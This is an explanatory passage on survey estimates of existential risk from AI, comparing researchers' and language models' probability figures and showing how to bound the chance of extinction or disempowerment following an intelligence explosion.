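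*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The models' average was 10 percent, while the middle 90 percent of researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 70 percent. But the models learned from human writing, including some about these surveys, so their average mostly reflects human opinion.

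### What a spread this wide can tell a reader

Experts disagree widely about the danger. Many think it is negligible, but in 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Concern about the danger is therefore not a fringe belief among researchers, though most of them don't expect such an outcome.

The estimates vary too much to give a single probability for a cost-benefit calculation. The median in the AI Impacts survey is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent, and there is no strong reason to prefer either. A government would do better to run the calculation at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent and see whether its decision changes. If a safety measure is worth its cost even at 0.1 percent, officials can adopt it without first agreeing on the probability.

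Estimates for an intelligence explosion are closer together, though they cover different outcomes. The lowest is an 8 percent chance that the pace of AI progress triples. The highest is about a 50 percent chance that technology would advance ten times as fast once machines can do every task. This range excludes Tadepalli's 49 percent because that figure is a share of simulations.

AI Impacts didn't ask how likely extinction would be if an explosion happened, but a person's other answers can set an upper limit. If a researcher gives an explosion a 50 percent chance and extinction or disempowerment by AI a 5 percent chance, the chance of such an outcome after an explosion can be at most 10 percent. It would be lower if AI could also cause extinction or disempowerment without an explosion. Someone who gives an explosion a 10 percent chance and extinction or disempowerment the same 5 percent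 could think an explosion would have as much as a 50 percent chance of leading to one of those outcomes.
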